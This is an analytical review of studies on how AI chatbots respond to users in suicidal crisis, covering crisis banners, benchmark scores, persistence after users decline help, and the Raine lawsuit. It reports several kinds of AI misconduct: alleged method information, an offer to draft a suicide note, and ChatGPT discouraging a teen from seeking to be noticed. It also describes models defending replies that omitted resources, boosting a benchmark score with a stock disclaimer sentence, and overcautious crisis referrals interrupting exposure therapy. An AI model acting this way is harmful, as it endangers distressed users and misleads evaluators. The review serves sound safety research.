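The most worrying result about banners comes from ChatGPT Health, a health feature OpenAI launched in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of patients and asked it how urgently each one needed care. Fourteen of the descriptions involved suicidal thoughts. The researchers ran each of these 16 times, varying details such as the patient's race and sex.

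The "Help is available" banner appeared for only four of the 14 vignettes, and in none of the 160 runs of the other ten. It was also less reliable for some of the patients who seemed to be in more danger. Of six vignettes about patients who were actively suicidal and had a method in mind, only one triggered the banner.

One pair of vignettes shows that irrelevant information can stop the banner from appearing. Both described the same 27-year-old man, who had been having suicidal thoughts for weeks and had thought of a method. The banner appeared in all 16 runs when the vignette described only his symptoms and history, but never when it also included normal blood test results, which don't make a suicidal man any safer.

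Even when the banner was missing, ChatGPT Health recommended that this patient see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It made the same recommendation with or without the test results, and the researchers considered it acceptable. But the banner's link to 988 would have been more useful to a user who needed to talk to someone that night.

The 14 vignettes aren't a representative sample of suicidal users, so the study doesn't show that the banner fails for 71% of them. The test also required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four levels of urgency, which most people don't ask a chatbot to do. OpenAI has changed its safeguards since the test, and no retest appears to have been published. Still, the contrast between 16 out of 16 and none out of 16 is strong evidence that the banner was unreliable at the time.

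Stamatis and colleagues got a much better result with Ash, using 20,000 real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. A language model searched the conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and clinicians reviewed the cases it flagged that Ash's own classifier had missed. They found three cases of self-harm without suicidal intent in which the user received no crisis resources, but no such cases involving suicide risk.

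Three is a minimum, because clinicians never saw conversations that both automated systems missed. From half of the conversations, they saw only those that the language model had flagged in at least three of four attempts. The company was evaluating its own product, and people who choose a mental health app may describe their distress more openly than people using a general assistant. But this is the only one of these audits that examined real conversations, and other companies could copy the method.

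### Whether the reply gives enough help

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested replies rather than banners, using 25 models from ten companies and 718 conversations about suicide, self-harm and related crises. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages. The user sent one message in 299 of the conversations and three in nearly all the rest.

Each conversation had its own list of about ten criteria for what a good reply should do or avoid. An AI drafted the criteria, and clinicians revised them and weighted them by importance. Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether the model's final reply met each criterion. A reply that met criteria worth 90 out of 120 points scored 75%. The judges agreed with the clinicians at least as well as the clinicians agreed with each other.

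The median model scored 71.4% and the best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%. Replies that clinicians had edited with the criteria in front of them scored 98.7%, which shows that the criteria could be met but isn't a fair comparison with models that couldn't see them. These are the results for each kind of criterion:

| What the criteria asked for | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Not moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
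| Not giving harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Suitable resources and safety steps | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Calming the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The models were good at avoiding harm but less good at giving practical help. The very low figure for disclaimers partly reflects the test's design, because the AI draft had put a disclaimer criterion into every conversation. Models also scored about the same whether the user was thinking about self-harm, planning it or already acting on it. This is a reason for concern because a human helper should respond differently as the danger grows, but each conversation had its own criteria, so the scores may not be comparable across stages.

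#### What the 35.3% means

Across all the models and repeated runs in the study, there were 36,337 conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis. In 12,824 of them (35.3%), the final reply still missed at least one resource or safety step that the clinicians had asked for. The share of such replies ranged from 15.9% for the strongest model to 69.6% for the weakest.

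Missing one step is very different from offering no help. A reply could tell the user to call 988 and still fail because the clinician also wanted it to suggest staying with a friend. Rein and colleagues therefore examined a random sample of 200 of the conversations that had missed a step:

| What the model offered | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|
| Some route to human help, anywhere in the conversation | 94.5% |
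| Some route to human help in the final reply | 82.0% |
| A crisis line or emergency service, anywhere in the conversation | 77.0% |
| No route adequate to the danger | 8.0% |
| No route to human help at all | 5.5% |

An AI model did most of this sorting, and one of the researchers checked 20 of the conversations. If the sample is representative, about 2% of conversations in which a model recognised the crisis offered no route to human help (5.5% of 35.3%). That is still too many when a million people a week may be having such conversations, but the problem is far smaller than one might assume from the 35.3% figure.

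These figures exclude the roughly one-third of conversations in which the model didn't meet every recognition criterion. Some of those replies may have been worse, but others may have been good, because the clinicians often disagreed about whether a reply had to name the user's distress or could just respond to it.

#### How far to trust the scores

Longer replies tended to score higher, since they had more chances to meet a criterion. Muse Spark 1.2 typically wrote 747 words, more than twice as many as the median model, and adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh. Someone in a crisis may not want to read a reply that long. Length doesn't explain the missing resources, though, because the longest quarter of replies missed a step almost as often (33.7% of the time) as the shortest quarter (36.5%).

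Rein and colleagues work or worked at Scale AI. Meta, whose models took the top three places, bought 49% of the company in 2025. This connection is a reason to be cautious about the ranking, although a panel of entirely different AI judges ranked the models in almost the same order. It matters less for the main finding, because every model missed some of the steps.

A high score also doesn't necessarily mean a better reply. Replies that clinicians said they would send scored only slightly higher, meeting 66.5% of the criteria on average, compared with 58.2% for replies they wouldn't send. The clinicians also barely agreed with each other about which replies to send.

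The researchers showed pairs of replies to 22 of the models. In each pair, the model had written one reply, which missed a criterion, and a clinician had edited the other to meet it. The models usually chose their own reply as better, even though they could nearly always tell which one met the criterion once they were shown it. When the missing item was a resource, they argued in 39.4% of cases that leaving it out was right. The study can't establish whether the models were wrong or some of the clinicians' criteria were unnecessary in context.

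#### Replies that never arrived

A safeguard sometimes prevented Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from replying, and the model returned an empty final message in 7.5% of its attempts. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% in those about planning a suicide. A filter that reacts to hostile language might produce this pattern, and it would leave some very distressed people without an answer.

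The next version, Fable 5.1, returned an empty message in 1.7% of attempts. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which the study didn't cover. The researchers accessed the models through the application programming interface (API) that software developers use. A consumer app might show a message or a banner instead of an empty reply.

#### Indirect signs of danger

Other audits have found that models handle direct statements better than hints. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested five models on 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets. Replies to explicit statements were generally reliable, but all five models dealt poorly with indirect or ambiguous signs of risk and often gave formulaic answers. Google's suicide box has a similar weakness with indirect signs. The rate of harmful replies differed greatly between models, but most of these models are now old,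 so the rates probably don't describe current assistants.

### What happens after the user says no

The study by Nepal and colleagues tested what a chatbot does when the user declines its referral. In September 2026, the researchers ran 150 conversations with each of 17 chatbots, or 2,550 in total. Every conversation followed the same plan:

1. The simulated user disclosed a wish to be dead, thoughts of suicide or an intention to act.
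2. When the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, for example by saying they would rather keep talking to the chatbot.
3. If the next reply still recommended outside help, the user declined again, up to ten times.
4. The user then changed the subject and chatted about medieval history.

Every conversation included a referral, and in 99.7% of them it came in the first reply. Nearly all of these first referrals named a specific resource, such as a crisis line. The chatbots differed more in persistence, which the researchers measured as the number of times a chatbot kept recommending outside help after the user refused it. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest average, at 9.94, and Claude Opus 5.5 the lowest, at 0.01. Eight chatbots stopped after a single refusal at least half the time.

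Persistence alone doesn't show how attentive a chatbot was, as these examples illustrate:

| Chatbot | Still recommending help after ten refusals | Replies to refusals that asked about safety | Recommended help again after the subject changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 97.0% | 89.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 99.2% | 54.7% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0% | 98.4% | 34.0% |
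| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 83.5% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 100% | 76.0% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about safety every time. It almost always stopped recommending help at once, but recommended it again in three-quarters of conversations after the subject changed. DeepSeek V4 Pro also stopped early and almost never recommended help again. Measuring only how long the models kept recommending help would show little difference between Opus and DeepSeek.

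This is partly because of how the researchers defined persistence. They stopped counting at the first reply without a referral, so a chatbot that used one message to ask about safety, and would have recommended a crisis line in the next, got the same score as one that had stopped making referrals altogether.

#### Severity and newer versions

Chatbots kept refusing a little longer when the user seemed to be in more danger, averaging 3.0 refusals after a passive wish to be dead and 4.3 after a stated intention to act. The number of refusals depended far more on the chatbot than on what the user had said.

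In all five product lines where the researchers tested two versions, the newer version persisted less. The fall was large only for OpenAI's two lines, where average persistence dropped by about half. Claude's persistence was already close to zero, and Gemini Flash's stayed near the maximum. The study can't show why persistence fell. Developers may have trained the newer models to respect a refusal, or the change may be a side effect of other training.

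#### Barriers and companionship

Only 173 of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help (2.0%) asked what was stopping them from seeking it. Barrier reduction messages begin with that question. The Koko and Dutch trials had conflicting results on whether such messages increase contact with crisis services, so we can't assume that asking more often would help. But a chatbot is well placed to ask, because the user is already talking to it and can answer in their own words.

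Chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a correlation of −0.80 across the 17 chatbots). When a simulated user declined help, Claude Opus 5 replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere," and also asked about safety. Such a reply could keep a frightened person talking during a crisis or make a crisis line seem unnecessary.

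An older model had the opposite problem and became less likely to invite users to continue the conversation as they revealed more risk factors. Judd, Vaz and colleagues found this in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, in which 43 mental health professionals and trainees played fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model from 2025. In Nepal and colleagues' study, 14 of the 17 chatbots offered to keep talking in more than 80% of their replies to refusals. The studies used different scripts, so they don't establish a trend, but withdrawing from the user no longer seems to be the usual failure.

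Like DistressBench, this study used APIs and didn't test the banners in consumer apps, so its low persistence scores don't mean that help disappears from a user's screen. Gemini's card, for example, should stay in view whatever the model writes.

### Why the headlines seem to conflict

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, October 2026) reported on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but "frequently fail to refer users to resources". Readers could draw the same conclusion from DistressBench's 35.3% figure. In the same month, however, Nepal and colleagues reported that every chatbot they tested had recommended outside help in every conversation.

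The two studies used different standards. Nepal and colleagues counted any recommendation to contact a person or service, including a friend. DistressBench required the specific resources and safety steps that a clinician had chosen for that conversation, and counted a response as falling short if it missed any of them. In about 98% of the DistressBench conversations where a model recognised the crisis, it offered some route to human help, so the two studies nearly agree under the looser standard.

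The two studies also checked for referrals at different points in the conversation. The 100% figure counts a referral at any point before the first refusal, while DistressBench graded only the final reply. A chatbot that gave a crisis line's number in its first message but not in its third would succeed in one study and could fail in the other. Among the sampled DistressBench conversations with more than one user message, 21% included a route to help early on but not in the final reply. Nepal and colleagues found the same tendency when they measured persistence.

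The conversations also differed. Every opening message in Nepal and colleagues' study expressed a wish to die or thoughts of suicide. DistressBench also included users with eating disorders, users with psychosis and users who only hinted at their distress, for whom the right referral is less obvious.

In *Large language models for late-life depression*, only 12 of 30 ChatGPT replies, 8 of 30 Gemini replies and 4 of 30 replies from the Chinese assistant Doubao gave a complete crisis response. As with DistressBench, a strict standard can produce a low score even when most replies contain something useful.

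### What happens after the reply

None of these audits recorded whether anyone contacted a crisis line. In Nepal and colleagues' study, the user was scripted to decline help whatever the assistant replied, so the study can't show whether ten recommendations persuade more people than one or drive more of them away. DistressBench also fixed the user's messages in advance. The Ash audit covered real people, but it checked only whether they had received crisis resources.

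A company could therefore improve its results on all of these tests without increasing contacts with crisis services. A chatbot with low persistence might also lead to more calls than one with high persistence, because people who feel listened to may stay in the conversation long enough to reconsider.

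## What the record implies for AI assistants

Chatbots' crisis-line referrals may turn out to have little effect, but the record on notices is weak evidence for that. Search engines and social networks have displayed numbers for the same crisis lines for years with little measured effect, though hardly anyone has measured what the notices do. A chatbot can also do things after a referral that a notice can't, some of them helpful and some dangerous.

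### The argument from notices to chatbots

The first premise, that notices have little measured effect, is true mainly because no published trial seems to have measured whether they change crisis-line contacts. Some researchers still treat the question as settled. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) call referrals from search engines "largely ineffective at promoting helpline uptake". They cite Cheng and Yom-Tov, whose search logs did not include phone calls.

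Nepal and colleagues write more cautiously that "only a minority call" after seeing crisis-line information in search results. They are right, but a minority may still be worth reaching. If 1.35 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent in conversations with ChatGPT, and referrals lead 1% of them to make a contact they would not otherwise have made, that is 13,500 people a week.

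The other premise, that a chatbot's referral works like a notice, holds in some ways. Someone who calls 988 because Gemini suggested it joins the same queue and speaks to the same counsellors as someone who tapped the number in Google's box. According to MDedge, researchers who surveyed young adults in Oregon suggested training crisis text line counsellors to respond more personally, but a chatbot can't make those responses more personal by wording its referral better.

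People's reluctance is also much the same. In the Oregon survey, 35% gave wanting to solve the problem themselves as a reason for not texting. A review cited by Nepal and colleagues found that programmes encouraging people to seek help for depression, anxiety and distress improved attitudes on average, but not behaviour. Chatbot users may be even harder to persuade, because some chose a chatbot to avoid talking to people. In Ajmani and colleagues' survey, 33% said they had feared being judged and 26% said they had not wanted to burden anyone.

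Chatbot referrals, like notices, have not been studied with a comparison group. This means we don't know their effect, but it doesn't give us reason to expect a small one.

#### What an assistant can add

Unlike a notice, which shows everyone the same few lines, an assistant can ask why someone won't call a crisis line and respond to the answer. It can also help them write to a friend and bring the subject up again an hour later. However, there is little evidence that these differences lead more people to get help.

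Trials of barrier reduction messages have had conflicting results, and chatbots rarely ask what is stopping someone from seeking help. In Nepal and colleagues' tests, GLM 5.3 asked about barriers most often, in 12.2% of its replies to refusals of help. The chatbots returned to the subject more often. After the simulated user moved on to medieval history, they recommended help again in 40% of conversations that began with a passive wish to be dead and 68% of those that began with an intention to act. Nobody has tested whether such a second recommendation changes what a real person does.

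Some evidence about human helpers is encouraging. In the survey *Receiving support for mental health problems from family and friends*, people whose helpers had responded in recommended ways tended to rate the support as more influential in their decision to seek professional help. The link was strong for the recommended responses to an immediate risk of suicide. But the same people rated both the support and its influence, so gratitude could have raised both ratings. Friends can also help in ways an AI assistant cannot, such as driving someone to a clinic or sitting with them while they call.

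An assistant can also do more damage than a notice, because it can recommend a crisis line in one message and weaken the case for calling in the next. The evidence on notices therefore sets no upper limit on how much assistants could help or harm.

### How people experience referrals

Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 American adults who had used an AI system during a mental health crisis, most often ChatGPT. Each person wrote about the occasion they remembered best. Forty-two of them (79%) were somewhat or extremely satisfied with the conversation. Afterwards, 22% used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care, 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer, and 16% went to sleep.

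Nobody reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had recommended one repeatedly. One respondent "kept getting frustrated" because the chatbot mostly told them to call a helpline, and they went to sleep without calling. More than half of the respondents (28) had never tried a helpline. Of the 25 who had, only three said they would often or always be likely to use one in a crisis. (The paper gives this as 5.6%, but that is three out of all 53. Out of 25, it is 12%.)

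The absence of helpline calls is weaker evidence than it looks. Only four people described turning to the chatbot while actively suicidal, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 53 received a referral. Many of the others had quarrelled with someone close to them or felt overwhelmed, so a crisis line may not have been the obvious next step. Even if about half of suicidal users called a helpline, a sample of four could include no callers. The Crisis Text Line researchers also appear to have cited this study when they reported that no one had followed a chatbot's referral, so the two reports shouldn't count as separate evidence.

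About 38% later sought help from another person, which is more encouraging. A study that counted only crisis-line contacts would have missed all of them. But some would probably have talked to someone anyway. One respondent called the chatbot a "life-saving bridge" because it calmed them enough to phone their regular therapist in the morning. They might have made that call after a bad night even without the chatbot.

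Ajmani and colleagues' recruitment probably favoured people with good experiences. They advertised in May and June 2025 on the website and in the newsletter of Mental Health America, an advocacy organisation, and accepted only people who had used AI in a crisis. Those who answered had survived, were interested in mental health and were willing to spend about 45 minutes describing what happened. Two-thirds were women and none were under 18. The researchers did not ask for transcripts, so they had only the respondents' recollections of what the chatbots wrote.

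#### Whether chatbot users avoid other people

People chosen for their symptoms rather than their use of AI seem less keen on chatbots. Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, asked 58 people with clinically significant depression or anxiety where they would seek help if they had suicidal thoughts. On average, they said they would be less likely to turn to a chatbot than to friends and family or to professionals.

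In a study of 58 people, those more willing to use a chatbot were also more willing to use anonymous online sources. Their willingness to use a chatbot had no detectable link with their willingness to turn to professionals or to friends and family, taken as a group. This gives little support to the idea that chatbots mainly attract people who avoid human help, but a study this small could easily miss a modest link.

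After adjusting for each person's general willingness to seek help, Heo and colleagues found that people more inclined to use a chatbot were less inclined to turn to friends and more inclined to turn to a partner. If this holds in a larger sample, an assistant that always suggests texting a friend may be suggesting the wrong person. But the study measured intentions, and the Dutch helpline trial showed that stated intentions can rise without a detectable increase in use of the link.

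#### Why the same referral can help or offend

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, studied what happens when a chatbot declines to engage with someone who wants mental health support. Such refusals often end with a recommendation to seek professional help. The researchers surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six users and ten professionals. (The total of 53 matches Ajmani and colleagues' survey by coincidence.)

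Users and professionals rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to the midpoint of 4. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. The examples came mostly from complaints in the news and on Reddit, so typical refusals might have scored higher.

The interviews help explain why opinions differed so much. One man, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided that it "did the right thing". For a disabled woman, the same referral pointed to a service she didn't feel safe using. She said that 988 had once checked her location, and she feared that another call could bring the police. A third user felt "infantilized" when he was told to see a doctor after remarking that alcohol now made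 him tired, because he already knew he could see one.

Tang and colleagues found that professionals generally supported referrals but understood why people might resent them. One said that giving someone only a crisis number could feel like "the AI is hanging up on them". She suggested asking the person which of two services they would be more likely to use. This would be easy to test because it changes only one sentence of the referral.

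### When a formulaic referral could do harm

A referral could do harm by making someone feel dismissed. Another professional in Tang and colleagues' study thought a hopeless person might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". People may also learn to leave suicide out of later conversations, or move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. One user switched from ChatGPT to Gemini after a refusal, but the refusal concerned religious questions, not suicidal thoughts. These harms are plausible, but six interviews can't show how common they are or whether they outweigh the benefits of referral.

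The law could make formulaic referrals more common. Tang and colleagues worry that rules such as California's encourage companies to adopt standard wording that is easy to defend in court. It is much easier for a company to prove that it displayed a crisis line's number than that a conversation suited the person having it.

A referral can also interrupt treatment. In prolonged exposure, a therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder, patients describe a traumatic memory in detail while a therapist helps them stay with it. The distress is intended, because patients need to learn that they can bear the memory without escaping it. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI models on 250 moments from simulated sessions of this kind and used three other AI models to judge the replies.

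In one example, a patient was reliving a car accident as part of a therapy exercise. A model trained on the therapy asked only for a distress rating. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite told the patient to focus on the sound of its voice and the feeling of their feet on the floor, and to contact emergency services or a crisis line if they couldn't keep themselves safe. Someone hearing that during the exercise might conclude that the memory itself was dangerous.

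The judges flagged 274 cases in which a model had brought crisis services into an exercise where they didn't belong. Gemini accounted for 139 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for two. These flags appear to be individual judges' verdicts, so a single reply could count up to three times. The judges also often disagreed about whether a reply was suitable for therapy. One approved 90% of replies on average, and another approved 52%.

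The study supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. It had no patients, so it couldn't measure harm. BN and colleagues blame safety training, but they didn't compare a model before and after that training, and Sonnet's result suggests that a model can be trained for safety without making this mistake often. Only six of the 250 moments involved an imminent risk of suicide or self-harm. The findings are a good reason to test assistants before using them in exposure therapy, but they don't justify withholding a crisis line from someone who tells an ordinary chatbot that they want to die.

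### Counting referrals in the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI replied in November that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). His parents said it had sometimes offered crisis resources but often had not, Fortune (2025) reported, which is compatible with OpenAI's count.

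The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the parents' lawyers, Edelson PC, also alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. If ChatGPT made exactly 100 referrals, it made about one for every four flagged messages, one for every two flagged with more than 50% confidence, or four for every message flagged with more than 90%. ChatGPT can therefore look negligent or diligent, depending on which messages we think called for a referral.

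A count of referrals leaves out ChatGPT's other replies, so even a referral after every flagged message wouldn't show that it had responded well. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave Adam information about methods and offered to draft a suicide note. When he wrote that he wanted to leave something where a person would find it and try to stop him, ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to leave it out and wrote, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." If that is accurate, ChatGPT discouraged the contact with other people that its referrals recommended.

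The timing of referrals also matters. MLex reports that, according to OpenAI, Adam told ChatGPT in his last weeks that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted. If so, telling him again to talk to someone he trusted may not have helped much. An assistant would have needed to ask what happened when he reached out, and help him find someone else if those people hadn't responded well.

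OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. It says he had shown significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). This history is relevant to what caused his death, but it doesn't settle whether the replies were acceptable, since a chatbot's replies could be dangerous even if the person would have died anyway, and someone could die despite excellent replies.

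Outsiders can't resolve the dispute from the published excerpts. OpenAI says the family quoted selectively, and the company gave the court the full transcripts under seal, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI later said that the court had combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California.

Speaking of Suicide (2025), a suicide-prevention website, describes another death that raises a similar problem. Laura Reiley says that ChatGPT advised her daughter Sophie to make a safety plan, get professional help and confide in people who loved her, but that it also helped Sophie write a suicide note. Those conversations would have passed an audit that checked only for referrals.

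### Four positions on what to do after a referral

People who agree that an assistant should recommend outside help still disagree about what it should do next. It could end the conversation, keep repeating the referral, carry on talking, or help the user reach a particular person. Under any of these policies, it can and should refuse to give information about suicide methods. No one appears to have compared the four policies with real users.

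#### Refer and end the conversation

Adam Raine's parents want a court to make OpenAI end conversations when a user mentions suicide or self-harm, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide*. The best argument for this is that an assistant can't give a dangerous reply in a conversation that has ended. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. Edelson PC's complaint cites OpenAI's test results for GPT-4o, the model Adam used. It scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single message and 73.5% when each test was a whole conversation. The longer tests may have contained harder requests, so length might not explain the whole drop.

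The main risk of a rule that makes an assistant give a crisis number and end the conversation when a user mentions suicide is that it leaves the person alone just after they have admitted to suicidal thoughts. They may call the number, or they may open another chatbot and choose their words more carefully. This rule also does nothing for people who never mention suicide directly.

The case for ending the conversation is strongest if a company can't keep its model from giving dangerous replies later. But such a company should also question whether the model is safe for distressed people who don't trigger the rule.

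#### Refer persistently

Suicidal people often change their minds, so someone who refuses help may accept it half an hour later. One clinician told Ajmani and colleagues that people often think about suicide and about getting help at the same time. An assistant that drops the subject after one refusal could miss the moment when the person is ready. Training courses for the public, such as QPR (Question, Persuade, Refer), teach people to ask about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and connect them with it.

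Persuading someone takes more than repeating a phone number, though. The most persistent chatbot in Nepal and colleagues' study rarely asked whether the user was safe. The main risk of repetition is that it annoys people or convinces them the assistant isn't listening, as it did for the frustrated respondent in Ajmani and colleagues' survey.

The direct evidence is limited and not encouraging. Nobody in that survey called a helpline after repeated referrals, and none of the people who saw ResourceBot's prompts reported using a crisis service. Both studies were small and lacked comparison groups, so they don't show that repeated referrals don't work, but they give companies little reason to assume that another referral will work after many have failed.

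#### Refer once and keep talking

Many people who turn to a chatbot in a crisis want someone to listen. In Ajmani and colleagues' survey, 44% had used the conversation to vent. If the worst of a suicidal crisis passes within hours, an assistant that keeps someone talking may help them through it. The person already has the crisis line's number and can call at any point. Continuing the conversation also respects the choice of someone who has decided not to call, perhaps because of a bad experience with the police or a hospital.

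The danger is that the assistant takes the place of other people. The Raine complaint describes a similar policy. It says that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced a rule requiring refusals with an instruction to give users "a space" to "feel heard and understood" and not to quit the conversation. The instruction also told ChatGPT not to encourage or enable self-harm. The Raines' lawyers blame this change for much of what followed. OpenAI says it had been training its models to respond supportively since early 2023, so the change may have been less abrupt than the complaint suggests.

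The evidence in favour is mostly that users like these conversations. That matters because people won't confide in an assistant they dislike. But someone could rate a conversation highly in a survey even if it had made them less likely to talk to anyone else. To detect this, researchers would need to find out whether people saw more or less of their friends, family and therapists over the following weeks.

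#### Act as a bridge to a person

Ajmani and colleagues favour using the conversation to prepare someone to contact another person. They draw on a model of behaviour change in which people first recognise that they need help, then prepare to get it, and only then act. Giving someone a crisis number skips the preparation. The assistant could instead say, "Let's figure out one person you could reach out to", then help with what to say and later ask how it went.

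The best argument for this approach is that it addresses obstacles that a phone number doesn't. Someone afraid of being a burden may find it easier to send a friend a message asking only for ten minutes on the phone. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature uses the same idea but requires people to choose someone before a crisis. One survey respondent had already used ChatGPT to write a difficult message, though it was to end a friendship.

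An AI assistant needs to ask who feels safe before it suggests contacting anyone, because the obvious person is sometimes part of the problem. About 40% of the respondents had turned to AI after a distressing event in a relationship. One wrote that her boyfriend was her only support and also the person she was having trouble with. Another was gay or transgender, had not come out, and lived among hostile people. Pressing either of them to contact someone close could make things worse.

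An assistant that asks more questions also collects more sensitive information. If users believe the assistant might pass it on without their agreement, they may stop confiding in it. Speaking of Suicide predicts that "far fewer" suicidal people would talk to ChatGPT if it began alerting the police, hotline staff or others. Although this is a guess, it is a reason to let the user send the message whenever there is time.

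Preparation also takes time that someone in immediate danger may not have. Ajmani and colleagues accept that their approach may not suit these cases. If a user says they are about to attempt suicide, the assistant should first urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line, or to get someone to stay with them.

For less urgent conversations, the bridge is the most promising of the four positions, because it keeps the referral and adds help that a notice can't give. The evidence for it is still indirect. In one small survey, some people talked to someone after using a chatbot, and people with good support from friends are more likely to seek professional help. Neither finding shows that people are more likely to send a message if an assistant helps them write it.

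## How the effect could be measured honestly

A company could test any of these four policies on its own users, but it would first have to decide what to count. The easiest things to count are poor measures of benefit, because each can rise without anyone being better off.

### Measures that mislead

A company can increase its referrals by making its classifier more sensitive or by repeating a crisis line's number in every reply. In the tests by Nepal and colleagues, a chatbot that still recommended help after the simulated user's tenth refusal had made at least 11 referrals in one conversation, none of which the user could accept.

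Referrals can also rise because people are in more danger. Hoffberg and colleagues describe a study of 646 calls to the Veterans Crisis Line in which 84% were counted as ending well, meaning the counsellor resolved the problem or referred the caller to local care. But 77% of higher-risk calls ended in a referral, compared with 49% of lower-risk ones, so a week with a larger share of higher-risk calls would have produced more referrals.

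Design changes can easily raise the number of clicks on a notice. If a notice fills a phone's screen and has a call button where people expect the close button, some people will tap it by mistake and hang up. A bigger button may also attract people who would otherwise have dialled the number by hand. Onie and colleagues counted a stay of more than two minutes on their website as engagement, so a wordier page might also have improved their results.

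Benchmarks score what an assistant writes to a scripted user. Every conversation in DistressBench has a safety-disclaimer criterion that most models rarely meet, so a developer could gain points throughout the test by adding one stock sentence to every reply. Rein and colleagues keep half of the conversations private to catch models trained on the published half, but the stock sentence would score equally well on both. They don't claim that higher scores go with less real-world harm. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) write in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* that no clinically grounded evaluation of general-purpose chatbots has been shown to predict outcomes for real users at high risk.

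A benchmark can also make a product look worse than it is. When Stamatis and colleagues tested the mental health app Ash on published questions about suicide and self-harm, they counted between 0.4% and 11.3% of its answers against it. In their audit of real conversations, only 0.38% of those flagged by a language model were failures. But the two rates measure different things, because the tests left out Ash's separate safety classifier and included direct answers to some low-risk questions, while the audit counted only missing crisis resources.

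Self-reports mislead when the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 people see a notice, 400 answer a follow-up question, and 160 of them say they called a crisis line. The reported rate is 40%. Now suppose a pushier notice leads the same number of people to call, but 100 non-callers who would otherwise have answered are annoyed and skip the question. The reported rate rises to 160 out of 300, or 53%.

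Satisfaction ratings are no more reliable. Most people in the Koko trial never answered the follow-up, but nearly 75% of those who did rated the chatbot's help as good. Jaroszewski and colleagues found no clear difference in these ratings between the two groups, even though more people in the message group reported using a crisis service. Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 adults who had turned to AI for support and had recently experienced mental health problems, and found that those with more severe problems were less keen on crisis escalation. An assistant trained to maximise satisfaction might therefore recommend help least often to the people who need it most.

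Confirmed use of services is much better evidence, but it is still a surrogate outcome. *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans* covered 102,709 veterans who had contacted the Veterans Crisis Line. The letters were associated with more use of mental health care but not with any change in suicide attempts. (The researchers also compared letters signed by a clinician with letters signed by a peer and found no difference.)

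### How many people a trial needs

A trial has to be large enough for a real effect to stand out from chance. Researchers usually choose a significance level of 5%, which means that if the notice did nothing, the trial would still report a difference 5% of the time. They also usually choose a power of 80%, which means that if the notice had the assumed effect, the trial would detect it 80% of the time. With two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

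n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ is the share of people who have the outcome without the notice, and p₂ is the share who have it with the notice. 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of p₁ − p₂, detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people.

Suppose the notice raises the share of people who contact a crisis line from 2% to 2.5%. The numerator of the formula is 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0244), or about 0.345, and the denominator is 0.005², or 0.000025, so each group needs about 13,800 people. The table adds two cases with deaths as the outcome. All the inputs are illustrative.

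| Outcome | Without the notice | With the notice | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with a crisis line | 2% | 2.5% | 13,800 |
| Suicide within a year, 10% reduction | 200 per 100,000 | 180 per 100,000 | 740,000 |
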